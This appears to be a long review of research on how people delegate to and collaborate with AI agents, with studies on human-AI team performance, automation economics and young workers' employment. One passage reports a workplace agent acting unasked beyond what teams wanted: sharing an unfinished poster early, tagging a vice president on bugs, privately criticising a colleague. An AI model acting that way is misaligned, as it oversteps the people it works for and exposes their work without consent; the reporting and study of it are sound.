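Claude decided more in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average difference was 0.37 points, and about two thirds of it arose because people delegated more in Claude Code even when producing the same kind of output. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

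Even among sessions that used the same class of model, Sonnet, Claude had 0.26 points more autonomy in Claude Code, so a better model doesn't explain all of the difference. The product seems to affect how much control people keep, though people who want to delegate may also be more likely to choose Claude Code.

In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction.

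In chat, people who had used Claude for at least six months gave fewer directive instructions than newer users and refined their work with it more often. The two findings are compatible, because knowing a subject is a different kind of experience from being familiar with a chatbot. Someone can also get more done with each instruction while giving more instructions.

Workers can keep the right to decide and still be unable to follow the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have started building tools to monitor the agents instead, so they see a selection of the work and have to trust the rest.

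### How developers divide the roles

Developers have more experience with agents than most workers. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) starts with what four well-known programmers published about their methods in 2025, then reports a 2026 survey of a wider group of developers.

In 2025, the four programmers gave agents only supporting roles. The programmers set the goals, chose the architecture and decided what information the agent would see. An agent could draft a specification or suggest alternatives but had no authority to choose between them. The programmers remained accountable for the result. By 2026 this was still broadly true, but agents were involved in many more of the activities.

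Developers described their ideal collaboration with agents in three ways. Most often, they divided the work into steps for people, steps for agents and steps to do together, with conditions for each. Some kept the parts they liked for themselves, without giving an engineering reason. Others thought collaboration runs through the whole development process and can't be divided into steps.

Ververs and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and don't generalise from it statistically. They chose the four programmers partly for their skill, so their habits in 2025 probably weren't typical. But the researchers asked people what they mean by "collaboration", which the usage data can't show. A team could agree to "collaborate" with an agent and still argue if one member expects to approve the design and then leave the agent alone while another expects to discuss every change. The researchers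 think that such differences are likely to cause conflict and that developers will have to keep redefining their roles as agents improve.

### Where wishes and behaviour agree

People want to hand over routine production and keep the judgement for themselves, and they mostly do. In the 2025 survey, online merchants rated automating revenue and expense calculations at 4.40, and statisticians rated automating reports with charts and tables at 4.50. Spreadsheets and slides are also among the tasks chat users most often leave to Claude. Graphic designers rated automating the creation of designs at only 1.78, and developers still decide on their programs' architecture.

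Claude users have similarly mixed wishes. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 of them for the June report, asking what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. More than half hoped that they would collaborate with AI on meaningful work or that their careers would still matter, and just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. Many people evidently want both, for different tasks.

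Wishes and behaviour seem to differ most on equal partnership, although the survey and the chat study measured it differently. The data also can't show whether people stay involved because they want to. Suppose the analyst asks for a chart, gets one for the wrong quarter, and has to correct first the quarter and then the labels. Anthropic's method could count this as augmentation, but the analyst would have preferred a correct chart on the first try. Since half of all chats contain friction, a fair amount of what looks like collaboration may be failed automation.

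### Who is missing from the data

Claude's usage data leaves out everyone who doesn't use Claude, whether they use another company's AI or avoid AI altogether. The study of 249,834 conversations covers only Claude's consumer plans, so it also leaves out people who use Claude through an employer's account. Many of the conversations it does cover aren't about work. In the June report, about 35 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations were personal on weekdays, and nearly half were personal at weekends.

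Use is very uneven between countries. In the September 2025 report, Anthropic divided each country's share of Claude.ai use by its share of the working-age population. The result was 4.6 for Singapore, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria.

The 9,700 survey respondents are not representative either. About 30 per cent work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of US workers, and people in transport, food service and construction are under-represented. Only 12 per cent of respondents are women. The share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations, so a sample with more women might show more collaboration.

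WORKBank includes some people missing from usage data, since its participants didn't need to use any particular AI product. But it covers only workers in the US, most of whom the researchers recruited online, and it leaves out occupations with fewer than ten participants. Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that some workers may have hidden their real views for fear of losing their jobs or being watched.

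The API data have a different gap, in that they show how much control a company chose to give Claude but not how much its workers wanted to keep. Automated support for payment and billing problems is common in these data. The staff who used to answer these questions might have wanted to pass on the simple ones and keep the difficult ones, but they aren't the ones using Claude, so the data don't include them.

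## Do more capable agents make better collaborators?

More capable AI usually improves the work of the people who use it, but a model that does well alone isn't reliably good at working with someone. A separate problem is that people have less to add when the AI is better than they are. An agent might not need an analyst's help to clean sales files, yet still be a poor partner on the sales report because it never asks what the manager wants to know.

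### What people added to earlier AI

Most experiments on whether people add anything to AI predate agents. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. The researchers converted the 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*. Apart from a correction for small samples, it is:

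*g = (average score together − average score alone) / standard deviation*

Combinations of humans and AI did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). On average, then, it was best to use only the stronger of the two.

When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54) but still better than people alone (*g* = 0.74). A more capable AI can therefore help people more, even as their involvement adds less to its results.

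One team of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on both of these:

| Task | People alone (per cent correct) | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

If we assume that people and the AI made mistakes independently, we can estimate how well people chose between the AI's answer and their own. On the hotel reviews, exactly one of the two answers would be right about 48 per cent of the time. People picked the right answer in about 60 per cent of those cases, and would have done better by always siding with the AI. On the birds, they picked the right answer in about 86 per cent of such cases, far more often than if they had always trusted themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people are better at judging when to trust the AI if they know the task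 well. Explaining the AI's answer or stating its confidence made no significant difference.

These results are a poor guide to office work with agents. About 85 per cent of them came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, and in nearly all the systems a person saw the AI's decision and then made the final one. For tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was slightly positive (0.19) but not distinguishable from zero. Only three experiments divided the task between people and the AI in advance, as an analyst might when using an agent.

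### Newer models, with and without people

The problem persists with language models. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several ways people can make the combined result worse than the AI's own, including rejecting correct advice they don't understand and becoming less vigilant after many accurate outputs.

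*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In its experiment, a language model used the output of a conventional planning algorithm to recommend how much stock to order, and a person made the final decision. These teams scored an average of 0.534 over three test cases. The model without a person and a person with only the algorithm both scored lower, with the better of the two at 0.484. The teams therefore gained about 10 per cent on a decision task, where the older experiments had mostly found losses.

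*CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to ordinary office work. The researchers paired 93 US freelancers with five agents on professional tasks that matched the freelancers' occupations, and an automated grader scored the results of 386 sessions on a 100-point scale. They also had agents do the tasks alone, with carefully written instructions. Working with an agent, the most skilled quarter of freelancers beat the agent's solo result 74 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the least skilled quarter.

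That gap is probably overstated, because the researchers estimated each worker's skill from the same sessions used to measure the gap. Workers completed about four sessions each, so someone who was lucky in two could land in the top quarter and also win most comparisons. The rankings weren't all luck, though, since workers who knew language models well tended to rank higher. The number of prompts they wrote had no clear relation to their scores. The comparison also doesn't account for the worker's time, including time spent checking.

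### Whose move is it?

A good partner should ask for a person's help when it is useful and otherwise work alone. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, tested whether models do this in a five-by-five maze. The model and a person each have a marker, and the team succeeds when either marker reaches the exit. Only one marker can move per turn, and the model decides whether to move its own, let the person move and suggest a direction, or let the person move without a suggestion.

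The aim is to finish in as few turns as possible, so the team should use the marker with the shorter route. The researchers varied which marker had the shorter route by changing the starting positions. The table shows how often each model gave the person the first move, as a percentage.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Model's route shorter | Routes equal | Person's route shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
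| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 0 | 0 | 82.5 |
| Command A+ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98 | 0 | 0 | 82.5 |
| Command R | 22 | 30 | 55 | 42.5 |

The three strong models usually involved the person when doing so helped and almost never when it didn't. Command R, an older and much weaker model, showed no such pattern. Across all three conditions, it gave the person 42.5 per cent of first moves, compared with 27.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ranking the models by how often they involved the person would therefore put Command R first, although it was the worst of the four.

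The strong models' mistakes also added few turns. When the person had the shorter route, teams with Qwen took 5.18 turns on average, and the minimum was five. We would expect about that average if Qwen wasted one move in each of the 17.5 per cent of games it started wrongly, then corrected itself.

This is a small demonstration, with only four models and four human players, all of whom were researchers on the study. The maze also makes the decision unusually easy, because the model can see both routes and count the steps. When the strong models let the person move, they nearly always suggested a direction, which was sensible because the person could see only the nearby part of the maze. At work, the person often knows things the agent doesn't. For example, an analyst may know what a store manager's note means, and an agent can't measure that advantage by looking at the file.

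### Rankings alone and with a partner

If capability were all that mattered, the agents that did best alone would also do best with people. To check this, Shao and colleagues had to separate the agent's contribution from the worker's. They treated each session's score as a sum:

*score = agent's skill + worker's skill + chance*

Because many freelancers used more than one agent, the researchers could estimate the freelancer's and the agent's effects on scores separately. If one freelancer scores ten points more than another with every agent they share, the difference is probably due to the freelancers. If both score higher with the same agent, the improvement is probably due to the agent.

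The table compares the three agents that people use from a terminal. The two scores are on slightly different scales, so only the order of the agents matters.

| Agent | Score alone | Collaboration score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 79.4 | 69.6 |
| Codex | 78.0 | 71.3 |
| Claude Code | 77.2 | 74.8 |

The agents' order with human partners is exactly the reverse of their solo order. The solo scores are close together, but Codex also beats Claude Code on three established benchmarks, so its lower rank with human partners is unlikely to reflect weaker solo ability. Product design may matter too. Claude Cowork, which runs the same model as Claude Code in a desktop app for people who don't program, had the highest collaboration score, 76.7.

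The ranking is less certain than the researchers' model suggests. The model puts the probability that Cowork is better than Claude Code above 99.9 per cent, but when the researchers repeatedly resampled their sessions, Cowork came first only 71 per cent of the time. The model also gives an agent the same skill with every partner, so it can't represent an agent that suits experts but confuses beginners.

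*RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, testing 11 models on 101 command-line tasks, but with a scripted user instead of a person. Each model did every task both alone, with complete instructions, and with the scripted user, who revealed details gradually, changed requirements and sometimes asked for something unsafe. In Claude Code, the average success rate was 47.4 per cent alone and 46.8 per cent with the user. The user's presence still changed the outcome of many runs, turning failure into success in 17.9 per cent and success into failure in 18.5 per cent.

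The researchers also scored how well models collaborated, for example whether they accepted corrections, admitted risks and asked before doing something destructive. They conclude that this score diverges sharply from success at the task. One way to check is with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how far two rankings agree:

*ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ρ between success alone and the collaboration score is 0.75 when the models run inside Claude Code, roughly 0.3 inside Codex and −0.05 inside a third program, Terminus-2. More capable models therefore tended to be better collaborators in Claude Code but not in Terminus-2.

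The program a model runs in can affect collaboration more than the choice of model does. With the scripted user, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded at 57.4 per cent of tasks in Claude Code and 54.5 per cent in Terminus-2, but its collaboration score was 53.5 in Claude Code and 14.6 in Terminus-2. The scoring rule exaggerates such gaps, because a model gets credit for a type of situation only if it handles that type perfectly at least 75 per cent of the time.

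Among successful runs with the user, 91 per cent still failed at least one collaboration check. This figure makes the models look worse than they are, because each task contained six situations to handle, and a model that got each one right two thirds of the time would fail at least one in about 91 per cent of runs. The individual results are more informative. Models followed a series of changing requirements 98.8 per cent of the time, but kept to earlier constraints only 54.4 per cent of the time and dealt properly with conflicting instructions 29.3 per cent of the time. An agent like this might switch a sales report from monthly to weekly figures when the analyst asked, but include the returned goods it had earlier been told to leave out. *Completion ≠ Collaboration* proposes judging agents partly by how well they engage with people's effort, which would make such failures count.

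### Working without turns

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a workspace where a person and an agent could edit the same document and message each other at any time. In 150 sessions, 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent to plan trips, analyse tabular data or write the related-work section of a research paper. They preferred the joint result to what an autonomous agent produced from the same initial request 86 per cent of the time for travel, 74 per cent for data and 66 per cent for related work.

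Part of this advantage came from what people told their partner along the way, such as which city they most wanted to see, which the autonomous agent never learned. People may also favour work they helped to make. But they still contribute by supplying details their first request left out, and a more capable agent can't replace that contribution unless it asks or guesses correctly.

The agents often collaborated poorly. They failed to communicate properly in 65 per cent of sessions, for example by working without reporting progress, and lost track of the situation in 40 per cent, sometimes repeating a question the person had already answered. These rates are two years old, but agents in *RealCLI* still forget earlier instructions. People compensated for many of these failures. With simulated users and a limit of 30 steps, collaborative agents often finished less of the work than autonomous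 ones, but real people made sure that every session produced a result.

Shao and colleagues also asked 20 professional travel planners and data analysts to compare this arrangement with one in which the person and the same agent had to take turns. Seventy per cent preferred working without turns, and one participant liked being able to "step in anytime to guide it".

### Fifty professionals and their own work

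The researchers chose the tasks in these experiments. For *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) instead recorded 50 professionals in 40 occupations working with agents on problems from their own jobs. Everyone used Claude, and some also used other AI tools. The 115 hours of recordings show the whole screen, including what people did with the agent's output after leaving the chat window.

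Two annotators labelled what happened to 692 of these outputs. People adopted 65.9 per cent unchanged, modified 19.1 per cent and rejected 15.0 per cent. In legal work they modified 41 per cent, about twice the rate of any other field. Adoption doesn't prove that an output was good, since someone may adopt a wrong figure without checking it. The researchers also encouraged people to use the agent often, and at every step in the second session, so the recordings don't show how often people would have chosen to use it.

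People were somewhat less satisfied when they and the agent worked at the same time (ρ = −0.24). This seems to conflict with *Collaborative Gym*, but that study changed the rules while keeping the agent the same. In *KOLAB*, people may have worked in parallel because the agent was slow, and its slowness may also have made them less satisfied. For example, a sound designer asked Claude to analyse a promotional video, and it spent about 20 minutes on the whole video and another ten on a fragment. By then the designer had finished most of the work they hadn't delegated, and they gave the step the lowest rating.

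### Predicting what the architect will do

Hayati and colleagues then tested whether models could predict how people would respond to an agent's work. In one recording, an architect gives Claude the outline of a floor and asks for a full room layout, which Claude delivers about half an hour later. The architect likes how it divides up the space, but rebuilds the walls in the design program Revit to fix how people would move through the lobby and storage areas. The annotators labelled the architect's response "modify".

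In the forecasting test, a model watches the recording from the architect's request until Claude delivers the layout. It must then predict whether the architect will adopt, modify or reject the layout, without seeing what happens in Revit. An agent that could predict the architect's changes might ask about the lobby before drawing it.

The researchers scored these predictions with F1, which combines precision (how many of the model's predictions of a label are right) with recall (how many of the true cases it finds):

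*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

They calculated F1 for each of the three labels and took the average, so a model that always predicts the most common label scores poorly. A model that predicted "adopt" every time would be right 65.9 per cent of the time. Its F1 would be 79.4 per cent for "adopt" and zero for the other two labels, for an average of 26.5 per cent.

GPT-6 Astra scored 51.3 per cent on about half the cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49.2 per cent on all of them. Both were poor at predicting rejections. When the models were also shown what the person did with the output, their scores rose only to 71.3 and 67.6 per cent. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from understanding a screen recording rather than anticipating people.

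Predicting an architect's responses is only a proxy for collaborating well. GPT-6 was mostly predicting responses to Claude's work, so the test doesn't show how well GPT-6 would have worked with the architect. An agent might foresee a rejection but have nothing better to offer, and an agent that can't foresee one could still ask what the architect wants. A human colleague watching the same recording might also struggle to predict the responses.

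The models also predicted how satisfied people were with each step. GPT-6's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the real ratings, the highest of the six models. But people gave 84.6 per cent of steps a 4 or 5 out of 5, and always guessing 5 produced a smaller average error than any model. Only 23 of the 435 ratings were 1 or 2, too few to show whether a model can recognise a collaboration that is going badly.

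### Unwritten rules

Working well with a whole team also requires knowing its unwritten rules. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. It had access to team chats and shared documents, and could act without being asked. The researchers, who work at Google, interviewed 17 people from 11 teams.

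The agent treated old notes as current policy and flagged differences between successive drafts as contradictions. One morning developers had to stop work to deal with its comments. It tagged a vice president in 16 software bugs. When a colleague asked how a poster was going, it shared a link to the unfinished version before the poster's author wanted anyone to see it. It privately criticized someone for the tone of a sarcastic joke. In one team, people stopped answering requests for help because the agent's reaction made it look as if someone was already dealing with them.

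The agent also did some things very well. It found a design document that had sat unnoticed in a chat for a month, and the team's technical lead then approved it. It uncovered a software bug by a route that one participant thought no human would have tried. Interviews can't establish how often the agent helped or hindered the team, but these examples suggest that some of its failures had little to do with technical skill. A more capable model might work out from the dates that a document was old, but it would find nothing in the shared folder to show that the poster was private.

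Several people thought an agent should earn its freedom to act, as a new employee does. One complained that the agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". Another team gave it low-stakes jobs in the team's own chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. Qadri and colleagues recommend this gradual approach, but it works less well for agents than for people. A manager who sees a new colleague solve hard problems can reasonably trust them with simple ones, but this agent could be excellent at debugging and still not know whom to leave out of a message. A team would have to test it on each kind of work before letting it do that work alone.

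## What happens to the rest of a job when agents take some of its steps?

When an agent takes over part of a job, the person's remaining work can become more or less valuable, depending on how the steps combine, whether people want more of what the job produces, and which steps needed expertise. In US payroll data, employment of young workers has fallen behind in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate, though it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to AI.

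### Why a better machine can make a person more valuable

A decade before his essay with Manyika, Autor argued in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that most work needs several inputs that can't replace one another, so improving one usually makes the others more valuable. One of his examples was the bank teller. Cash machines let US banks run each branch with fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them. Tellers spent less time handling cash and more time selling services such as loans. The number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010.

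In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer published a simple model of work that depends on every part being done well. He named it after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains* explains that output in the model is the quality of every component multiplied together, so a single bad part can make all the good ones worthless. Imas applies this in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* to jobs such as drumming, where keeping time for most of a song isn't good enough.

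Suppose the analyst's sales report has three steps: cleaning the data, calculating the totals and building the slides. Let the quality of a step be the chance that it doesn't spoil the report. The chance of a good report is then:

*Q = q₁ × q₂ × q₃*

If the analyst does each step at a quality of 0.8, *Q* is 0.512. The table shows what happens when an agent cleans the data at a quality of 0.99, and what the company gains if the analyst also gets better at building slides.

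| Who cleans the data | Slides at 0.8 | Slides at 0.9 | Gain from better slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst (0.8) | 0.512 | 0.576 | 0.064 |
| The agent (0.99) | 0.634 | 0.713 | 0.079 |

When the analyst makes better slides, the number of good reports per thousand rises by 64 if the analyst also cleans the data, and by 79 if the agent cleans it. The gain from the analyst's skill is 24 per cent larger with the agent because bad data spoils fewer of the reports that have good slides.

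This result depends on multiplying the steps. If the analyst's job were to answer 30 unrelated questions from store managers, one wrong answer wouldn't spoil the other 29. Answering one question well would be worth the same no matter who answered the rest. Most jobs probably combine both kinds of work.

### More time for the remaining steps

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's model to automation and assumes the worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the steps. When a machine takes over one step, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

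Suppose the analyst has three hours for the report. A step reaches a quality of 0.80 with one hour's work, 0.82 with an hour and a half, and 0.95 with three uninterrupted hours. The table shows the chance of a good report with each of two machines. All these numbers are invented.

| Steps the machine does | Analyst's hours per remaining step | Machine quality 0.75 | Machine quality 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
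| None | 1 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| One | 1.5 | 0.504 | 0.666 |
| Two | 3 | 0.534 | 0.931 |
| All three | – | 0.422 | 0.970 |

The weaker machine is worse than the analyst at every step. Giving it one step makes the report slightly worse, so a company that tested it on a single step would reject it. But giving it two steps makes the report better, because the analyst then has time to do the last step very well. Gans and Goldfarb similarly find that companies may have to automate several tasks together, even when machines improve gradually.

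Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. They therefore criticise the usual measures of AI exposure, which add up scores for separate tasks. They conclude that if the tasks depend on one another, these measures overstate how many workers AI will displace.

### When the worker doesn't gain

With the better machine, the company has the best chance of a good report if it automates all three steps. When only one step is left to the analyst, that step is worth more than it was before, but so is replacing it. If people do the other two steps at a quality of 0.8, replacing a human step of the same quality with the machine adds 0.122 to the chance of a good report. If the machine already does the other two, the same replacement adds 0.186. The model therefore predicts that a person's work can keep gaining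 value until a machine does it better, and then lose all of that value.

The order of a job's steps may affect how soon agents take over the rest of it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* reports that AI does less of a job when the steps suited to AI are scattered among the others. An analyst who has to make a judgement between every two automated steps is therefore probably safer from automation than one who only polishes the slides at the end.

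Demand can also fail to grow. If a machine takes over a step that used a third of the analysts' time, keeping them all fully employed takes one and a half times as many reports. Banks wanted more branches, but a manager who reads four quarterly reports a year may not need six. Analysts could spend the spare time improving each report, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model, but only if the company thinks better reports are worth paying for.

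Even if the remaining work becomes more valuable to the company, the worker's pay depends partly on how many other people could do it. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, found that automation had opposite effects depending on which tasks it removed:

| Tasks that automation removed | Wages in the occupation | Employment in the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Those needing less expertise | Rose | Fell |
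| Those needing more expertise | Fell | Rose |

If an agent cleans the files and the analyst still has to interpret the results, fewer people are qualified for the work that is left. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains that this pushes out less expert workers and raises the pay of those who remain. But if the agent interprets the results and the analyst only collects files and formats slides, many more people can do the job, so pay tends to fall even though productivity has risen.

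Autor and Thompson point out that the same task can count as expert work in one occupation and not in another. Cleaning data may be the easiest part of an analyst's job and the hardest part of a clerk's. An agent that cleans data could then raise analysts' pay and lower clerks'. Pay and the number of jobs in an occupation may well move in opposite directions.

### Automation and augmentation in the payroll data

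Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tested whether the way people use AI predicts changes in employment. They used records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms.

The study separates automation from augmentation using Anthropic's labels for Claude conversations, which depend on how the user talks to the model. For each occupation, it calculates the share of related conversations with each label, then ranks occupations by each share. An occupation can rank fairly high on both because some conversations get neither label.

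In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 per cent in AI-exposed occupations relative to other occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers had stayed stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automated work rather than helping workers do it.

Their August 2026 update puts the gap for young workers at 19 per cent. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. The shortfall is:

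*(1.10 − 0.89) / 1.10 = 0.19*

The two headline figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer one doesn't adjust for changes at individual firms. By the newer measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has still widened.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also put automation, augmentation and overall use of Claude in a single regression to estimate how each is associated with employment when the other two are held constant. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher in automation. The difference was 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and shrank with age. Newer data on Claude use gave similar results.

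Augmentation had no significant association with young workers' employment. Among workers aged 41 to 49, employment grew about 2 points faster for each standard deviation increase in augmentation. These results suggest that augmentation is associated with slightly faster employment growth for experienced workers, but not that it creates jobs for everyone.

The ranking by augmentation partly reflects how much people use Claude. The average occupation in the lowest fifth accounted for 0.01 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.33 per cent in the highest fifth. But the results were similar when the researchers left out occupations with little Claude use.

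The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent overall. Young workers fell behind because firms hired fewer of them, even though they left or lost their jobs at a lower rate than before.

One possible reason for the difference between age groups is that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than the knowledge experienced workers gain from practice. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge, but this pattern was not significant after the researchers adjusted for education. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend on practical knowledge, even after the same adjustment.

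Base pay differed little between more and less exposed occupations, although Autor and Thompson's findings would also predict changes in pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the effects of removing expert and less expert tasks may cancel out, or that pay may be slow to adjust. Their data also exclude bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid, highly exposed occupations.

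### Evidence of a smaller effect

According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the economists Lambert and Schindler (2026) instead found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker after they accounted for remote work. People can do many jobs exposed to AI from home, and remote work may make employers less willing to take on beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. The two teams also defined junior workers differently.

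The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows almost no gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The payroll data show a gap of 13.2 points over a comparable period. That is far outside the survey's interval, so the gap may be much bigger at the firms in the payroll sample, which are larger than average, than in the country as a whole. The comparison stops in 2024, so it can't show whether the survey's gap has since widened too.

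Education is another possible explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 to 9 percentage points, and in a second sample it was no longer significant. Employers may have cut back on young graduates for reasons other than AI, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic. But AI is good at much of what a degree teaches, so allowing for education may remove part of AI's real effect. The regression that separates automation from augmentation doesn't include education.

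According to TechInformed, the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but tentative evidence of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25. Both can be true because unemployment statistics usually classify people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets hired as an analyst isn't counted as an unemployed analyst.

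Whether AI automates or augments work seems to predict where young workers' employment fell behind, at least at the firms in the payroll sample. But using AI differently might not have saved their jobs. People may delegate whole tasks to AI most often in occupations with very standardised work, where employers may have been cutting entry-level jobs anyway.

### Inside 58 companies

Interviews can better explain why employers hire fewer people. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies. All the companies are Anthropic's customers, so the study leaves out any that had rejected AI or used only a competitor's. It also means the interviewees were talking to a supplier. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers chose companies for their variety, so the study's proportions aren't estimates for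 the whole economy.

*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two described someone losing a job because the company eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies hired more because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

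This fits the payroll data, although a company can only guess how many people it would have hired without AI. The small number of layoffs also leaves out contractors, who don't count as laid-off employees when they lose work. Many companies cut back on them, especially abroad.

Demand helps explain why there were so few layoffs. Interviewees said they valued AI mostly for increasing output and less for cutting costs. About half of these uses sped up or extended existing work, and the rest improved products and services or created new ones. But more output didn't always mean more staff. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent after an agent began checking documents against its approval rules.

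Anthropic's researchers contrast three ways of adopting AI, including top-down automation, in which managers decide what to automate. This approach could make employees fear for their jobs or feel watched, and the experts needed to make a workflow function could turn against it. The O-ring model shows why their cooperation matters. If an agent cleans the data with a quality of 0.99 but the quality of each of the analyst's two remaining steps falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the chance of a good report is 0.485, which is lower than before the agent was introduced.

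In bottom-up experimentation, employees find their own uses for AI. Sales, operations and finance staff with no technical training built tools that would once have required a developer. Of about 100 examples of software built with AI, 80 per cent automated work that people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets. But one person's faster step can create work for somebody else. At one company, keen users flooded the IT team with AI-written instructions, including one set that was seven pages long.

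The most valuable uses came from reorganising work around AI. Some companies gave one employee responsibility for a whole workflow. Others moved staff to bottlenecks that AI couldn't handle, such as code review or strategic decisions. Gans and Goldfarb's model predicts that the second approach helps, because time saved on one step goes to the steps that limit the result. The interviews can't measure how large the benefit was, and companies that reorganised successfully may have been better managed to begin with.

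Anthropic has seen similar changes among its own staff. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior positions make up a smaller share of its technical hiring, and that hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise. Employees are also producing more code, closing more sales and processing more contracts per person. Anthropic builds the agents and uses them unusually heavily, so other companies may change more slowly or differently.

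The shift towards judgement creates a training problem. One company in the interview study decided it no longer needed junior analysts because executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. But an executive still has to notice when a query counts returned goods as sales. Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question by writing such queries and defending the results. The company may save several salaries now but have no experienced analysts to promote in ten years.

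## Should agent research start from how people work?

Researchers should start from people's work when they choose which problems agents should solve and how to score the results. They have much less reason to make agents work the way people do. For example, an executive who queries a database without an analyst needs an agent that can find out what the executive means by "sales" and show where a figure came from, but the agent doesn't need to open the same windows an analyst would.

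Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for software in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*. Four of them, including the first author, also worked on *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*

### What coding research rewards

Some researchers argue that most work on coding agents aims only to get agents to finish harder software tasks alone. Teams build harder benchmarks, then software that helps models solve them, then training environments that supply more tasks of the same kind. Agents are usually scored on whether their code passes a set of tests, which doesn't measure how long the user spent explaining the task or how hard the result was to check.

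Agents often produce plausible code, so Wang, Yang and colleagues think the main obstacles for users are now telling an agent what they want, changing its course and checking its work. They expect each advance to help users less if researchers keep pursuing harder tasks.

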